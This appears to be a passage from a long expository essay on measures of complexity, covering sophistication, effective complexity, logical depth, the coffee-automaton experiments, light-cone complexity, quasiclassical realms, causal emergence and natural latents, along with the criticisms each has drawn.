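If the program did not have to halt, every string would have a sophistication of at most about log n, because S could be the set of all strings whose complexity is at most K(x). A program can list these strings by running all programs of at most that length in parallel and printing their outputs, although it cannot determine when the list is complete. It needs only the number K(x), which takes about log n bits.

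Sophistication depends heavily on the cutoff. Suppose that one of the rare, highly sophisticated strings is a million bits long and has a K of 999,900, using the convention of Aaronson and colleagues that every program is given the string's length as input. The set of all million-bit strings has a very short description, and its total is about 1,000,000 bits, or 100 more than K. At a cutoff of 10 this set does not qualify, and the string's sophistication can be close to a million bits. Raising the cutoff to slightly above 100 allows the set to qualify, and the sophistication falls to a few bits.

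A change of reference machine can have the same effect. If K differs by at most k bits between two machines, moving from one to the other can raise K(S) by k bits and lower K(x) by k bits, so a set that qualifies at cutoff c on the first machine is guaranteed to qualify on the second only at c + 2k. If k is in the hundreds, as Kolmogorov supposed for reasonable machines, this shift is much larger than the one from 10 to 100. So although the invariance theorem limits how much K can differ between two machines, sophistication at a fixed cutoff may still differ by almost the whole length of the string.

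Luís Antunes and Lance Fortnow fixed this with coarse sophistication, which adds the cutoff to the sophistication at that cutoff and takes the smallest sum over all cutoffs. Nobody has to choose c any more, because each extra bit of cutoff adds one bit to the sum. The string in the example now has a value of little more than 100. Coarse sophistication also limits the effect of the choice of machine. By the reasoning above, moving to another machine adds at most 2k bits to the cutoff and k bits to K(S), so coarse sophistication changes by no more than 3k bits.

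The repair does lower the maximum effective complexity, however. An n-bit string x can be described by the set containing only x, which has a complexity of about K(x), or by the set of all n-bit strings, which leaves a surplus of about n − K(x). The smaller of these is never more than n/2. In the 2011 paper, Ay and colleagues prove this limit, apart from a term of about log n, for a coarse version of effective complexity, and show that some strings come close to it. But for almost every output of a stationary process, the coarse value divided by the length goes to zero, so the repair does not make ordinary outputs complex.

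### The output of short random programs

The strongest objection to maximising sophistication is an argument by Aaronson and colleagues that anything a short program with access to random bits can produce almost certainly has low sophistication. They apply it to a simulation of cream mixing into coffee, which has a simple starting state and a simple random rule. Let P be such a program, x its output, and S the set of all outputs about as probable as x. Describing S takes only P and a rough figure for the probability, and that figure takes about log n bits. Nearly every member of S is generic, meaning that the shortest way to specify it, given S, is to state its position in a list of S's members. By the counting argument, fewer than one member in a thousand has a description ten bits shorter than that. So the sophistication of x is almost certainly little more than the length of P.

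If P is 500 bits long and its output x is a million bits long, K(x) may be close to a million, but the sophistication of x will rarely be much above 520. Aaronson and colleagues conclude that sophistication is irrelevant to the coffee cup and other physical systems, because it never becomes large in them. They add that the only known way to produce a highly sophisticated string is a somewhat exotic mathematical construction.

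The argument seems to extend to parts of a system. Suppose that the laws of physics and the starting state of the universe amount to a short random program. A forest can then be described by that program plus an instruction to cut out one region of space and time. Locating the region at the scale of the Planck length and Planck time takes four coordinates of about 200 bits each, and specifying its size takes a few hundred bits more. At a cutoff of a similar size, a forest and a patch of desert would each have a sophistication of perhaps one or two thousand bits plus the length of the laws. We don't know whether the universe has such a short description, but the argument applies to any world that does.

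Aaronson and colleagues suggest limiting the resources, such as computing time, of the program that lists S and of the one that finds x in S. Their argument then no longer applies, because listing all the outputs with a given probability may take too long. But someone would have to choose the time limit, which adds another free parameter.

The limit would at least make the measure computable. Without one, no program can compute sophistication, which is also harder to approximate than K. Finding a shorter program for a string improves the estimate of K, but approximating sophistication requires searching simultaneously for the best set and the best way to specify the string within it. Wiesner and Ladyman count effective complexity among the classic measures that began as thought experiments and that nobody can use on real systems.

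### McAllister's objection

The philosopher James McAllister (2003), in *Effective Complexity as a Measure of Information Content*, argues that a string has no unique effective complexity. If the string is a set of empirical data, the value depends on the investigators' cognitive and practical interests. If it is a purely formal object, the value is close to zero, equal to K, or arbitrary, depending on the extra criterion for picking out the regular part. He concludes that effective complexity is unsuitable as a measure of information content.

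McAllister makes this reasoning clearest in an earlier paper on a related dispute, *Phenomena and Patterns in Data Sets* (1997), which argues against James Bogen and James Woodward's view that phenomena belong to the natural order and show up as patterns in data. McAllister replies that one can describe any data set as a pattern plus noise in infinitely many ways, where noise means only the mathematical difference between the pattern and the data. A set of weather records contains a daily cycle with one level of noise, an annual cycle with another, and a century-long cycle with a third. It also contains a very complicated pattern with no noise. Measurements of the melting point of lead fit a horizontal line, but they also fit patterns in which the melting point varies with air pressure or a magnetic field. In his view, all of these patterns have an equal claim to be the phenomenon, and each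 investigator stipulates which ones count.

The minimising rule resolves part of this problem. Suppose the records are hourly temperatures over a century, 876,600 readings, and compare an ensemble that contains only the daily cycle with one that also contains the annual cycle. Adding the annual cycle takes perhaps a hundred bits, for its period, size and timing. Suppose that it halves the spread of the deviations and, as a simplification, that the deviations are independent of one another. Each reading then takes one bit less to specify, so the total information falls by about 876,600 bits. The ensemble with only the daily cycle therefore has too much total information to qualify. The pattern that fits every reading exactly does qualify, but its K(E) is far too large to be the minimum. Under the rule, these patterns are not equally acceptable, and the calculation determines the level of noise.

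The rule is itself one of the extra criteria McAllister mentions, but people need to adopt it only once for all strings, and everyone who adopts it with the same machine and allowance gets the same number. His list of possible values for formal strings also fits the rule fairly well. Minimising K(E) alone gives a value close to zero, and minimising H(E) alone gives K(x). The full rule gives a value that is not arbitrary, but it is close to zero for almost every string.

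The objection still holds for empirical data. Anyone who wants a larger value there has to supply constraints, because the rule has already used everything that shortens the description of the data. Gell-Mann and Lloyd accept this and call their measure subjective. As far as Ay and colleagues know, nobody else has explicitly built subjective prior knowledge into a measure of complexity. Gell-Mann and Lloyd therefore disagree with McAllister mainly about whether such a measure is still useful. It can be useful to a scientist who says which features of the data a theory has to explain. Given the same century of temperatures, a fruit grower might accept only ensembles in which the late frosts of particular years were likely, while a hotel owner might insist on the hot summers. Both could apply the rule correctly and report different effective complexities.

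## Logical depth, its cutoff and its machine

Effective complexity and sophistication both count bits, and both are tiny for anything that a short random program can produce. Bennett (2012), in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, argues that organised things are distinguished by how much computing it takes to produce them from a nearly shortest description, and that bits are the wrong unit. Vitányi (2019), in *Logical depth for reversible Turing machines*, gives the example of a book on number theory. Its theorems all follow from a few definitions, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low, but deriving them takes a very long time.

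The logical depth of a string x at cutoff b is

depth_b(x) = the smallest T(p) such that U(p) = x and |p| ≤ K(x) + b,

where T(p) is the number of steps that the reference machine U takes to run p. Raising b admits more programs, so depth can only stay the same or fall.

Without a cutoff, depth would be the running time of the shortest program alone, which is fragile. A program one bit longer might run a million times faster, and on a slightly different machine it might be the shorter one. Bennett also gives the cutoff b a statistical meaning by treating each program for x as a hypothesis about how x came about, and superfluous bits as ad hoc assumptions. Believing that x came from a fast program 30 bits longer than necessary is like believing that a fair coin came up tails 30 times in a row.

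The definition has two other versions. In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett feeds a machine random bits and considers only the runs that print x. If fewer than one in 2^b of these runs finish within t steps, x is t-deep with b bits of confidence. The other version allows any program that can be compressed by at most b bits, even if it is much longer than the shortest program for x. In *On the Logical Depth Function and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, Antunes, Souto and colleagues (2013) prove that these two versions agree up to a shift in b of about K(b) bits, which is roughly 17 bits plus a constant when b is 1,000.

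### Zeros, coin tosses and π

Zeros and coin tosses both remain shallow under the exact definition. The program that copies out a million tosses is almost as short as any other program that outputs them, so it is allowed even with a small cutoff.

The digits of π are the usual example of a deep string, but Bennett writes only that the second million digits may be deep, because nobody has ruled out a short program that prints them quickly. Known methods compute n digits in a time only a little more than proportional to n, so π can't be as deep as its reputation suggests.

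Bennett proves that deep strings exist by describing a program that searches for one. Given a length N, say 10,000 bits, the program simulates every computation of fewer than 2^N steps and works out, for each N-bit string, the probability that a machine running on random bits prints it within that time. It then prints the first string whose probability is below 2^(−N/2). Such a string must exist because there are 2^N strings and their probabilities add up to at most 1.

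The search program needs about log N bits to state N and c bits of instructions, so the string has a short description. But a program of l bits contributes 2^(−l) to the probability, so every program that prints the string in under 2^N steps is longer than N/2 bits, which is 5,000 bits for N = 10,000. If c is 1,000, the depth is at least 2^10,000 steps at every cutoff up to nearly 4,000 bits. Bennett calls the search "utterly nonphysical" because its running time is doubly exponential in N.

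### The slow growth law

Under Bennett's slow growth law, a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. The deterministic half has a short proof if we measure an object's depth by how compressible its fast programs are. Suppose that every program that prints y in under d steps is compressible by at least 1,000 bits, and that a process with a 300-bit description turns x into y in t steps. If a program p prints x in under d − t steps, then putting the description of the process in front of p gives a program that prints y in under d steps. This longer program is compressible by at least 1,000 bits. The description accounts for at most about 300 of them, so p is compressible by at least about 700. Since this is true of every such p, x was already nearly as deep as y.

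The law limits only increases in depth that arise within the system. A flask of sterile nutrient becomes much deeper when someone adds a single bacterium, because the bacterium carries evidence of a long evolution. Its billions of descendants add very little, since copying is quick. Once they have all died and decayed into carbon dioxide, water and so on, the flask is shallow again.

The depth of a whole also isn't the sum of the depths of its parts. Let x be a deep string and r a random string of the same length. Let y be the string that has 0 wherever x and r agree and 1 wherever they differ. Then y is as random as r, so r and y are each almost certainly shallow. But anyone who has both can quickly recover x, so the pair is deep. A goal that added up the depths of the parts would miss the depth of the pair.

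### Program lengths and machine speed

Changing the reference machine from U to V affects both the lengths of programs and their running times. For lengths, let m be the combined length of two interpreters, one that runs U's programs on V and one that runs V's programs on U. If a program is within b bits of the shortest for a string on U, putting the first interpreter in front of it gives a program within b + m bits of the shortest for that string on V. Bennett estimates that such overheads are typically a few thousand bits, and expects depth to be reasonably robust only for strings longer than that.

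Running times on different machines can differ by much more than an additive constant. In Bennett's example, one machine needs t² + 4t + 23 steps for what another does in t, which turns a million steps into about a trillion. A quadratic gap does occur when checking whether a string reads the same backwards. A Turing machine with one tape has to move back and forth, so its time grows with the square of the string's length, while with two tapes the time grows in proportion to the length. Ay and colleagues reduce the problem by choosing a two-tape reference machine that can simulate t steps of any Turing machine with more tapes in a constant times t log t steps.

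Bennett defends machine independence by arguing that these differences are small compared with the ones he cares about. He states that depth is the same on different machines up to a polynomial change in the running time and a change in the confidence b of an additive constant plus a term of order log b. A polynomial change hardly matters when one string takes a million steps and another takes 2^10,000. Still, he answered "Less so" when asked after his talk whether depth was as independent of the computer as algorithmic complexity.

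The polynomial can also have an enormous constant. Suppose the string x that the machine V prints from the one-bit program 0 is Bennett's deep 10,000-bit string instead of a record of coin tosses. Then x is shallow on V at every cutoff. The short interpreter test that Rathmanner and Hutter considered does not exclude V, because the ordinary machine can imitate V using only the search program, which is about a thousand bits long, and a few more instructions. The imitation would take more than 2^10,000 steps to run the program 0, so a test that protects depth has to require interpreters that are fast as well as short.

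In the same discussion, Albrecht asked about an operating system that prints the human genome whenever someone presses H. Bennett replied that such a computer could not fairly count as simple, and that algorithmic entropies would still change by at most an additive constant. That is true of entropies, but the genome's depth on this computer would be at most the time needed to print it.

### One bit of cutoff

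Antunes and colleagues found that, for every large enough length n, there is a string whose depth falls between some b and b + 1 by an amount that no computable function of n can bound. The Busy Beaver function, the longest running time of any halting program of at most a given length, does bound the drop, but it grows faster than every computable function.

At b = 0 only the shortest programs for x count. No computable function of n bounds the running time of the fastest of these for every n-bit string x. If such a bound existed, K(x) could be computed by running all programs of up to slightly more than n bits for that long and picking the shortest that prints x, but K(x) is uncomputable. At a b slightly above n, the program that copies x out also counts, and it takes about n log n steps. The whole fall in depth therefore happens within little more than n increases of b, so at least one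 of them must produce an uncomputably large part of it.

The published proof, in *On the rate of decrease in logical depth* (Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, 2017), relied on the false assumption that a string's shortest program is its only incompressible one. Vitányi later pointed out that a longer incompressible program may run faster, and he argued for the same result using reversible machines, which can run every computation backwards. The error doesn't affect depth as defined at the start of this section, because at b = 0 only shortest programs qualify. For the version with compressible programs, Bennett's search gives the same result if one replaces 2^N with a faster-growing computable function.

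The cutoff can decide which of two strings is deeper. Suppose string A has a depth of 10^12 steps at every cutoff b below 50 and a million steps from 50 on, while string B has a depth of 10^9 steps at every cutoff up to 10,000. A is then a thousand times deeper than B at b = 20 but a thousand times shallower at b = 100.

Antunes and Fortnow removed the cutoff from sophistication by adding it to the value, which works because both are measured in bits. Depth is measured in steps, so doing the same there would require a rate for converting steps into bits. Bennett considers the lack of such a rate a merit of his definition, since any rate would be arbitrary. He prefers to set the cutoff b at a value that is safe in context, but that leaves the choice to whoever judges the context.

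### High effective complexity implies great depth

Ay and colleagues prove an unexpected link between depth and effective complexity. Let C(x) be the plain Kolmogorov complexity of x, and let f be any strictly increasing computable function, such as f(n) = 2^n. If the effective complexity of x is above

K(C(x)) + K(b) + K(f) + a constant,

then depth_b(x) is greater than f(C(x)). For a million-bit string the first term is at most about 29 bits, so apart from the constant the threshold is low. The theorem requires that K(x) be close to C(x) + K(C(x)), which holds for most strings, and that the allowance Δ in the effective complexity be somewhat larger than b.

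To see why, suppose x did have a fast program within b bits of the shortest. Consider the ensemble of all strings that some program of at most C(x) + b bits produces within the permitted time. A short program can list these strings by running every candidate for that time, so the ensemble has a short description. It has fewer than 2^(C(x)+b+1) members, which keeps its total information within Δ of K(x). It therefore qualifies as an ensemble for x, and the effective complexity of x is below the threshold.

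The implication does not hold in reverse, because a very deep string can have low effective complexity. Bennett's search produces strings of depth 2^N with descriptions of only about log N + c bits, and effective complexity can't exceed K(x) by more than Δ.

With f(n) = 2^n, a string above the threshold whose C(x) is 10,000 bits would take more than 2^10,000 steps to compute, far more than any physical process could plausibly perform. By the slow growth law, nothing in nature is likely to have produced one. Aaronson and colleagues likewise argue that physical systems never become highly sophisticated. Depth has an advantage as a goal to maximise, since ordinary processes can increase it gradually.

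### Counting parallel steps

A machine that prints one bit at a time needs at least n steps to print n bits, so an agent that maximised the number of steps could raise its score by tossing more coins and recording the results. Comparing depth with length would prevent this, but someone would have to choose how, for example by ratio or by difference. A million-bit string that takes 10^9 steps has a higher ratio of depth to length than a 10^12-bit string that takes 10^13 steps, but a smaller difference between depth and length.

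Machta, in *Complexity, parallel computation and statistical physics*, avoids the problem by counting parallel steps. His reference computer has many processors that share a memory, and in one step each processor can read a memory cell, do a simple calculation and write to a cell. The number of processors may grow as a power of the problem size. The parallel depth of a system is the number of steps that the most efficient algorithm on this computer needs to generate a typical state. Like entropy, it is a property of an ensemble, not of a single string.

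Machta measures depth on a parallel computer mainly because a larger sample of the same gas is not more complex, although one processor needs more time to simulate it. With one processor for each molecule, the number of steps hardly depends on the size of the sample. He also wants to discount the time that signals take to travel, and processors with a shared memory can exchange data in a couple of steps over any distance. A hurricane forms in days and a spiral galaxy in hundreds of millions of years, but he regards them as roughly equal in complexity, since the galaxy forms slowly mainly because it is so large.

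Depth measured in sequential steps and depth measured in parallel steps can rank the same things in opposite orders. Suppose a tank holds 10^24 gas molecules and a hundred parallel steps are enough to generate a typical state. Suppose a bacterial colony, modelled as a million interacting parts, needs 10^9 parallel steps because each stage depends on the one before. A single processor needs at least 10^24 steps to write out the state of the tank, but only about 10^15 to simulate the colony. The tank is therefore at least a billion times deeper by sequential steps, and the colony is ten million times deeper by parallel steps.

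Parallel depth still depends on the grain of the description, since Machta requires someone to specify a system's degrees of freedom first. A galaxy described as a distribution of mass has a depth comparable to a hurricane's, but it would be far deeper if the description included planets and their inhabitants. He expects the hurricane to have nearly the same depth whether one describes it as a moving fluid or molecule by molecule, because its gases are locally close to equilibrium.

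### Comparisons that survive

Agents told to maximise logical depth can rely on some comparisons whatever reasonable machine they use. Suppose the cutoff is 5,000 bits, the interpreters between machines U and V have a combined length of 2,000 bits, and each machine simulates t steps of the other in t² + 4t + 23 steps. Let y have a program on U that is within 3,000 bits of the shortest and runs for a million steps. Run through an interpreter on V, that program is within 5,000 bits of the shortest there, so y's depth on V is at most about 10^12. If every program for x on U within 7,000 bits of the shortest takes more than about 10^24 steps, then x's depth on V exceeds 10^12, and x is deeper than y on both machines. If each machine simulates t steps of the other in t log t steps, the threshold for x falls from 10^24 to about 5 × 10^8 steps.

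An x that meets this condition must be much longer than its shortest program. Otherwise, a program that simply prints x would be within 7,000 bits of the shortest. A sonnet of 600 characters is 4,800 bits in the usual encoding. At a cutoff of 5,000 bits, a program that prints it letter by letter qualifies, so every such sonnet is shallow. A lower cutoff might distinguish between sonnets, but it would be well within the range where a change of machine can reverse the order of depth.

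Even when a comparison of depth would hold, agents may be unable to establish it. Bennett points out that proving an object deep takes exponential effort, and that nobody can prove an object shallow, because a shorter, slow program that is still running might eventually output it.

The comparisons that matter to people may also involve small differences in depth. Bennett thinks a beer-can pull-tab on the ground is a worthless by-product of evolution, but so implausible without evolution that it may make the ground nearly as deep as the civilisation that produced the beer. Asked to compare the top of a beer can with the Alhambra, he called the palace "deeper, but maybe not much". He added that, on a parallel machine, a civilisation is deeper than its pull-tab only if it contains things that are not plausible by-products of making beer cans. The difference may be greater on a serial machine,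 so an agent using depth to decide how much to spend on protecting the Alhambra would need to know which kind of machine to use.

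## Whether a system's own dynamics can fix the level of detail

Logical depth, entropy and effective complexity all need a level of detail before they apply to a forest or a cup of coffee. So far that level has come from an observer's instruments and interests or, on Rovelli's account, from whatever a system happens to interact with. Some physicists hope that a system's own laws of motion sort its microstates into macrostates, without an observer having to choose. For example, we can predict a cup of coffee's temperature a minute from now fairly well from its temperature now, but from the positions of a thousand arbitrarily chosen molecules we can predict almost nothing, not even where those molecules will be. That difference seems to be a property of the coffee, so observers with different senses and instruments should find it too.

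### Cream and coffee on a grid

In 2011, the physicist Sean Carroll asked why closed systems seem to become more complex and then less so, while their entropy only rises. A layer of cream on black coffee is easy to describe, and so is a fully mixed cup, but the tendrils that form in between are harder to describe. Aaronson, in *The First Law of Complexodynamics*, a blog post from the same year, proposed measuring this complexity with a version of sophistication that limits the running time of programs. Carroll replied in the comments that he would rather fix the level of detail in advance, and that our eyes set it because they cannot follow single molecules. Aaronson answered that he had found no satisfactory way to formalise macrostates.

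Aaronson and colleagues later tried a coarse-graining on a simulated cup of coffee. The cup is a square grid, 100 cells wide in the runs they picture, and starts with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. In the interacting model, each cell holds one particle, and at every step the program swaps one randomly chosen pair of neighbouring cream and coffee particles. In the non-interacting model, any number of cream particles can share a cell, and each moves to a random neighbouring cell at every step.

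To measure complexity, the program replaces each cell with the average of a square of cells around it. It then rounds each average to one of three brightness levels (mostly coffee, mixed, mostly cream) and compresses the picture with gzip. The size of the compressed file is the cup's apparent complexity. The compressed size of the original picture serves as a proxy for the cup's entropy.

Aaronson and colleagues use the automaton's dynamics to answer the charge that averaging over squares is arbitrary. Particles move only between neighbouring cells, so nearby cells affect one another first, and averaging over a compact patch follows this pattern of cause and effect. They note that diamonds would fit the pattern slightly better. But this argument justifies only the shape of the patches. They chose the width of the squares by experiment, and nothing in the motion of the particles suggests using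 three brightness levels.

With three levels, apparent complexity rose and then fell in both models, while entropy increased. The peak was higher on larger grids, in proportion to the width of the cup.

Aaronson and colleagues suspected that some of this came from rounding. When the cup shades smoothly from white to black, some row of cells lies right on the border between two brightness levels. Each cell in that row is rounded randomly to one level or the other, so the row looks like a series of coin tosses, which gzip cannot compress well. This artefact also grows in proportion to the width of the cup.

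They therefore used seven levels and added a correction that changes any cell within one level of the most common value in its row to that value. The rise then almost disappeared in the non-interacting model but remained in the interacting one. A later reproduction by the programmer MathisFederico, *The Coffee Automaton*, gives similar results for the interacting model and no rise in the non-interacting one, but it is a hobby project that nobody seems to have reviewed.

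A proof supports the flat curve. If the left and right edges of the grid join up, every cell in a row has the same expected amount of cream. The particles move independently, so the amount in a large enough square almost always stays close to its expected value. After a correction of at most one brightness level, the whole picture is what one would calculate from the grid's width n and the number of steps t. Its Kolmogorov complexity is therefore at most

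log n + log t + a constant.

For a grid a million cells wide after 10^12 steps, this comes to about 60 bits plus the constant. With ten brightness levels, the proof requires squares much wider than 92 cells on that grid, which is a mild restriction. On a grid 100 cells wide, the squares would have to be much wider than 55 cells, so the proof has little bearing on the small cups in the simulation.

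### The rise that remained

A few days after the paper went online, the mathematician Brent Werness found that the interacting cup does not become complex either. Aaronson and colleagues explain in a correction that this follows from Thomas Liggett's 2009 theorem about particles that move at random but cannot share a cell. They now think the remaining rise is probably the same rounding artefact, which they had only partly removed.

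Aaronson and colleagues promised a revised paper within a few months, but none seems to have appeared. The preprint server lists only the version they submitted on 27 May 2014, and the entry in Caltech's library contains only the submitted manuscript.

The correction removes the paper's only example of complexity rising and falling, but it doesn't refute the idea. Random walks in which particles only bump into one another produce no tendrils. Aaronson and colleagues suggested a different model, in which the tip of a tendril wanders through the coffee and leaves a trail of cream. Carroll had guessed something similar in 2011, when he remarked that an undisturbed cup, unlike the one he had poked with a spoon for his picture, would probably mix evenly and stay simple.

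The episode also shows how much the result can depend on choices that the dynamics leave open. The particles and their laws were the same in both measurements of the non-interacting cup, but its measured complexity rose with three brightness levels and stayed low with seven and a row correction. A theorem could show which result to trust in this case, but there is usually no such theorem for a real cup, let alone a forest.

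The number of levels matters again in Ruijgrok (2026), *The information-theoretic complexity of differentiable functions*, which returns to the cup example, with a cup that has only a vertical dimension. Ruijgrok divides 800 segments into 20 groups, averages each group, and rounds the averages to 12 brightness levels. The complexity is the number of runs of equal values from top to bottom. It starts at 2 (white, then black), rises to 12 and ends at 1. Because the averaged cup only gets darker from top to bottom, each level can form at most one run, so the peak of 12 is the most that 12 levels allow, and six levels would have limited it to 6.

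Ruijgrok also has a measure without levels. It takes the smallest number of flat steps that approximate a curve to within an error ε, multiplies this number by ε, and lets ε shrink to zero. It also rises and falls as the cream spreads, and it no longer depends on the fineness of the grid. It still depends on the choice of flat steps, which Ruijgrok made because human eyes are good at edges and contrasts. For hearing, sine waves would be the right choice. With steps, a cosine wave with seven and a half cycles scores about 6.9 and a sharp jump from black to white scores 0. With waves, the cosine needs one term and the jump needs infinitely many, so their order reverses.

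*Measuring Complexity through Average Symmetry (2015)* uses another measure, which scores patterns by their symmetries, and applies it to a gas that starts in the left half of a square box 100 cells wide. Averaged over 100 runs, the score rises to a maximum and then falls as the gas spreads, without any tendrils. So whether a simple gas like this becomes complex on its way to equilibrium depends on the measure, even when the laws of motion are almost the same.

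### Light cones

The statistician Cosma Shalizi and two colleagues proposed a measure in 2004 that avoids averaging. It uses light cones. The past light cone of a cell at a given moment contains everything that could have influenced it, and its future light cone contains everything it could influence. In an automaton where influence spreads one cell per step, the rules alone determine both. Aaronson and colleagues define the light-cone complexity of a cell as

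H(past) + H(future) − H(past and future together),

where H is Shannon's entropy. This is the number of bits about the cell's future that its past reveals. It is zero for a grid that never changes from a uniform white, because there is nothing to learn. It is also zero if every cell is a fresh coin toss at every step, because the past then gives no information about the future.

Aaronson and colleagues praise the measure because what it quantifies is clear and the cones involve little arbitrariness. They also describe a case where it gives a misleading result. Suppose only one randomly chosen particle moves at each step. Long after the coffee and cream have mixed, the cup contains only slowly changing noise, but the complexity stays large because the cup's past and future contain nearly the same noise.

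An even simpler case is a row of random bits that never change. If we look back and ahead by 100 steps, both cones cover the same 201 cells, and the complexity is 201 bits. If we look 1,000 steps each way, it is 2,001 bits. The complexity of this frozen noise therefore grows without limit as we look further. Shalizi's group looked only one step each way, partly because the number of samples needed for an estimate grows exponentially with the number of steps.

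The light cones also depend on having cells. An automaton comes with its cells, but a physicist applying the measure to real coffee must first choose the cells and the values they can take. Using the actual speed of light to define the cones would not help much. Light crosses a cup in about a third of a nanosecond, so on the time scale of mixing, every part of the cup lies in the light cone of every other part. One could use the speed at which cream drifts instead, but that means having already chosen to track cream and coffee.

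### Quasiclassical realms

Before developing effective complexity with Lloyd, Gell-Mann worked with the physicist James Hartle to find a natural level of detail in quantum mechanics. They describe the universe by sets of alternative histories, each a sequence of events at some level of detail. Quantum mechanics can assign consistent probabilities to the histories in a set only if the set decoheres, meaning that its histories do not interfere with one another. Gell-Mann and Hartle note in *Strong Decoherence* that decoherence requires coarse-graining except in pathological cases. The finest description, on which the entropy of a closed system never changes, is therefore generally unavailable for physical reasons.

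Many sets of histories decohere, and most of them look nothing like the familiar world. Gell-Mann and Hartle single out the quasiclassical realms, which are decohering sets whose histories mostly follow classical laws and are as detailed as these conditions allow. The realm we live in is described by quantities such as energy and momentum, added up over small volumes. The volumes must be large enough that their contents don't interfere and have enough inertia to resist the surrounding noise, but no larger, because a finer description would then still work.

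These limits narrow the choice of grain but leave some room. A cube of air one micrometre wide holds about 25 million molecules, and that number fluctuates by chance by about 0.02 per cent. In a cube a tenth of a millimetre wide, the fluctuation is about one part in five million. The demand for detail favours the smaller cube if a fluctuation of 0.02 per cent counts as predictable enough, but the definition sets no threshold. The choice makes almost no difference to the entropy of a room full of air. It could make a large difference to the complexity of a storm, because a list of the energy in every cube is a million times as long for the smaller cubes.

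Hartle and Gell-Mann (2021), in *A Measure of Classicality*, try to turn the definition into a single number. They apply Gell-Mann and Lloyd's total information, the sum of complexity and entropy, to an ensemble of histories. The realm with the lowest sum is the most classical. The entropy term here favours predictable histories and fine detail. They want the result to be a feature of the universe and "not a matter of choice by an observer".

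The sum of entropy and complexity does not achieve this on its own. One can describe the universe at every moment by asking only whether it is in its actual quantum state. The answer is always yes, so the entropy is zero, and if the initial state is simple, the complexity is small. The sum is then tiny, but the description contains no rivers or planets. This is the counterpart of the ensemble that contains only one string.

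Hartle and Gell-Mann propose to exclude such cases with further restrictions, perhaps based on the locality of physical interactions, but they do not state these exactly. The complexity term also depends on a reference machine. Hartle and Gell-Mann leave open whether our realm would be essentially the only one to qualify, and think that applying the measure even to a simple chain of particles would be a major research effort.

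The physicists Fay Dowker and Adrian Kent were less hopeful. In a study of this approach from the 1990s, they argued that quantum mechanics needs an additional principle to select one set of histories, and that without it the theory could not explain why a world that has been classical so far should stay that way. If the hydrodynamic variables are the only ones that work, which is still a conjecture, physics would fix the level of detail for describing the ordinary world within fairly narrow limits.

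### Causal emergence

In 2013, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi, proposed comparing levels of detail by the strength of cause and effect at each. Suppose an experimenter sets a system to each of its states with equal probability and watches which state comes next. The effective information is the number of bits that the chosen state provides about the next one. The experimenter can calculate it for the microstates and for any grouping of them. If some grouping has more effective information than the microstates, Hoel and his colleagues call this causal emergence, and the grouping with the most is the natural scale for describing the system.

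For example, suppose a system has eight states. From any of the first seven, it jumps at random to one of those seven, and from the eighth it stays where it is. If all eight starting states are equally likely, so are all eight next states, which gives an entropy of 3 bits. Knowing the starting state leaves log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits, of uncertainty for each of the first seven states and none for the eighth, which averages 2.46 bits. The effective information is the difference, 0.54 bits. If we group the first seven states into one macrostate, the system has two macrostates and never leaves the one it starts in. The effective information is then 1 bit, and none of the other 4,139 ways of grouping the eight states gives more.

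This result depends on the equal probabilities, so the dynamics alone do not fix the level of detail. If the experimenter sets the eighth state half of the time and divides the other half equally among the first seven, the microstates also give 1 bit. The philosopher Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee criticised Hoel's account in 2022 partly because the equal probabilities come from outside the system.

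They also depend on how finely we divide the system into microstates. Suppose a better microscope shows that the eighth state is really seven states, among which the system jumps at random. There are now fourteen microstates in two sets of seven, and their effective information is log 14 − log 7 = 1 bit. The two macrostates still give 1 bit, so the causal emergence has disappeared, although the system has not changed.

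Causal emergence also doesn't help with the problem of constant entropy in a closed system. If a system has N microstates and reversible, deterministic laws, each microstate leads to a different next one, so the effective information of the microstates is log N. Grouping them into M < N macrostates gives at most log M, so the finest scale always has the most effective information. Macrostates can have more only where the microscopic laws are random or merge different states, or where we have already left something out of the description.

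Hoel's *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) revises his earlier theory, which looked only for the single best scale. The new version treats a system's scales as slices of one larger object and calculates how much each adds to the system's causal workings. A computer, for instance, can have causal structure in its circuits, machine code and operating system. In another 2025 paper, Hoel and Abel Jansma classify systems by whether the causal contributions lie mostly at the top of the hierarchy, at the bottom, or in between. This seems a more plausible picture of computers and organisms, but it gives up the hope that a system's dynamics select one level of detail.

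### Natural latents

In their 2025 paper *Natural Latents*, John Wentworth and David Lorell consider two agents who agree on the probabilities of everything they can observe but explain their observations with different hidden variables, or latents. Wentworth and Lorell ask when one agent's variable must be a function of the other's, so that the two can translate between their concepts.

Suppose a mint makes two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 30 per cent of the time and one that does so 70 per cent of the time. Someone picks a coin and tosses it in two batches of a thousand. Once we know which kind it is, the first batch gives no further information about the second. Wentworth and Lorell call this property mediation. Either batch alone is also almost certainly enough to identify the kind of coin, since the chance that a 30 per cent coin lands heads at least 500 times in a thousand is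 below one in 10^37. They call this second property redundancy, and a variable that has both is a natural latent.

The core of their theorem has a short proof in the exact case. Let A be a variable that mediates between the two batches, and let B be a variable that can be calculated from either batch alone. Given the value of A, the two batches are independent, but the value of B calculated from the first always equals the value calculated from the second. Two independent quantities can always agree only if they never vary, so B is a function of A. A natural latent has both properties, so if two agents each use one, each variable is a function of the other, and they differ only in how their values are labelled. Wentworth and Lorell prove a similar result for the case where the two properties hold only approximately.

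This may explain why physicists in different places arrive at the same notion of temperature. They can measure the temperature from either of two distant samples of a gas in equilibrium, and the samples have little else in common, except perhaps a few quantities like pressure. This result is stronger than what the other approaches offer, because it shows why agents with different theories would end up with the same variable, whatever they care about.

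Many systems have no natural latent, however. Two fair bits that agree 90 per cent of the time are one example. All four combinations can occur, so any variable that each bit determines on its own must be constant, and a constant cannot explain why the bits agree. Allowing approximation does not help much. If we use the first bit as the latent, 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it remain after we see the second. If we use a constant, 0.53 bits of shared information remain unexplained.

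A natural latent also depends on how we divide the observations into parts. Suppose the mint's setting each day determines the share of each kind of coin it makes. If the parts are batches of tosses of a single coin, the natural latent is the kind of that coin. If they are large samples of coins from the same day, it is the mint's setting. Both are real features of the mint, but a gambler would need to know the coin's kind, and a factory inspector would need to know the mint's setting.

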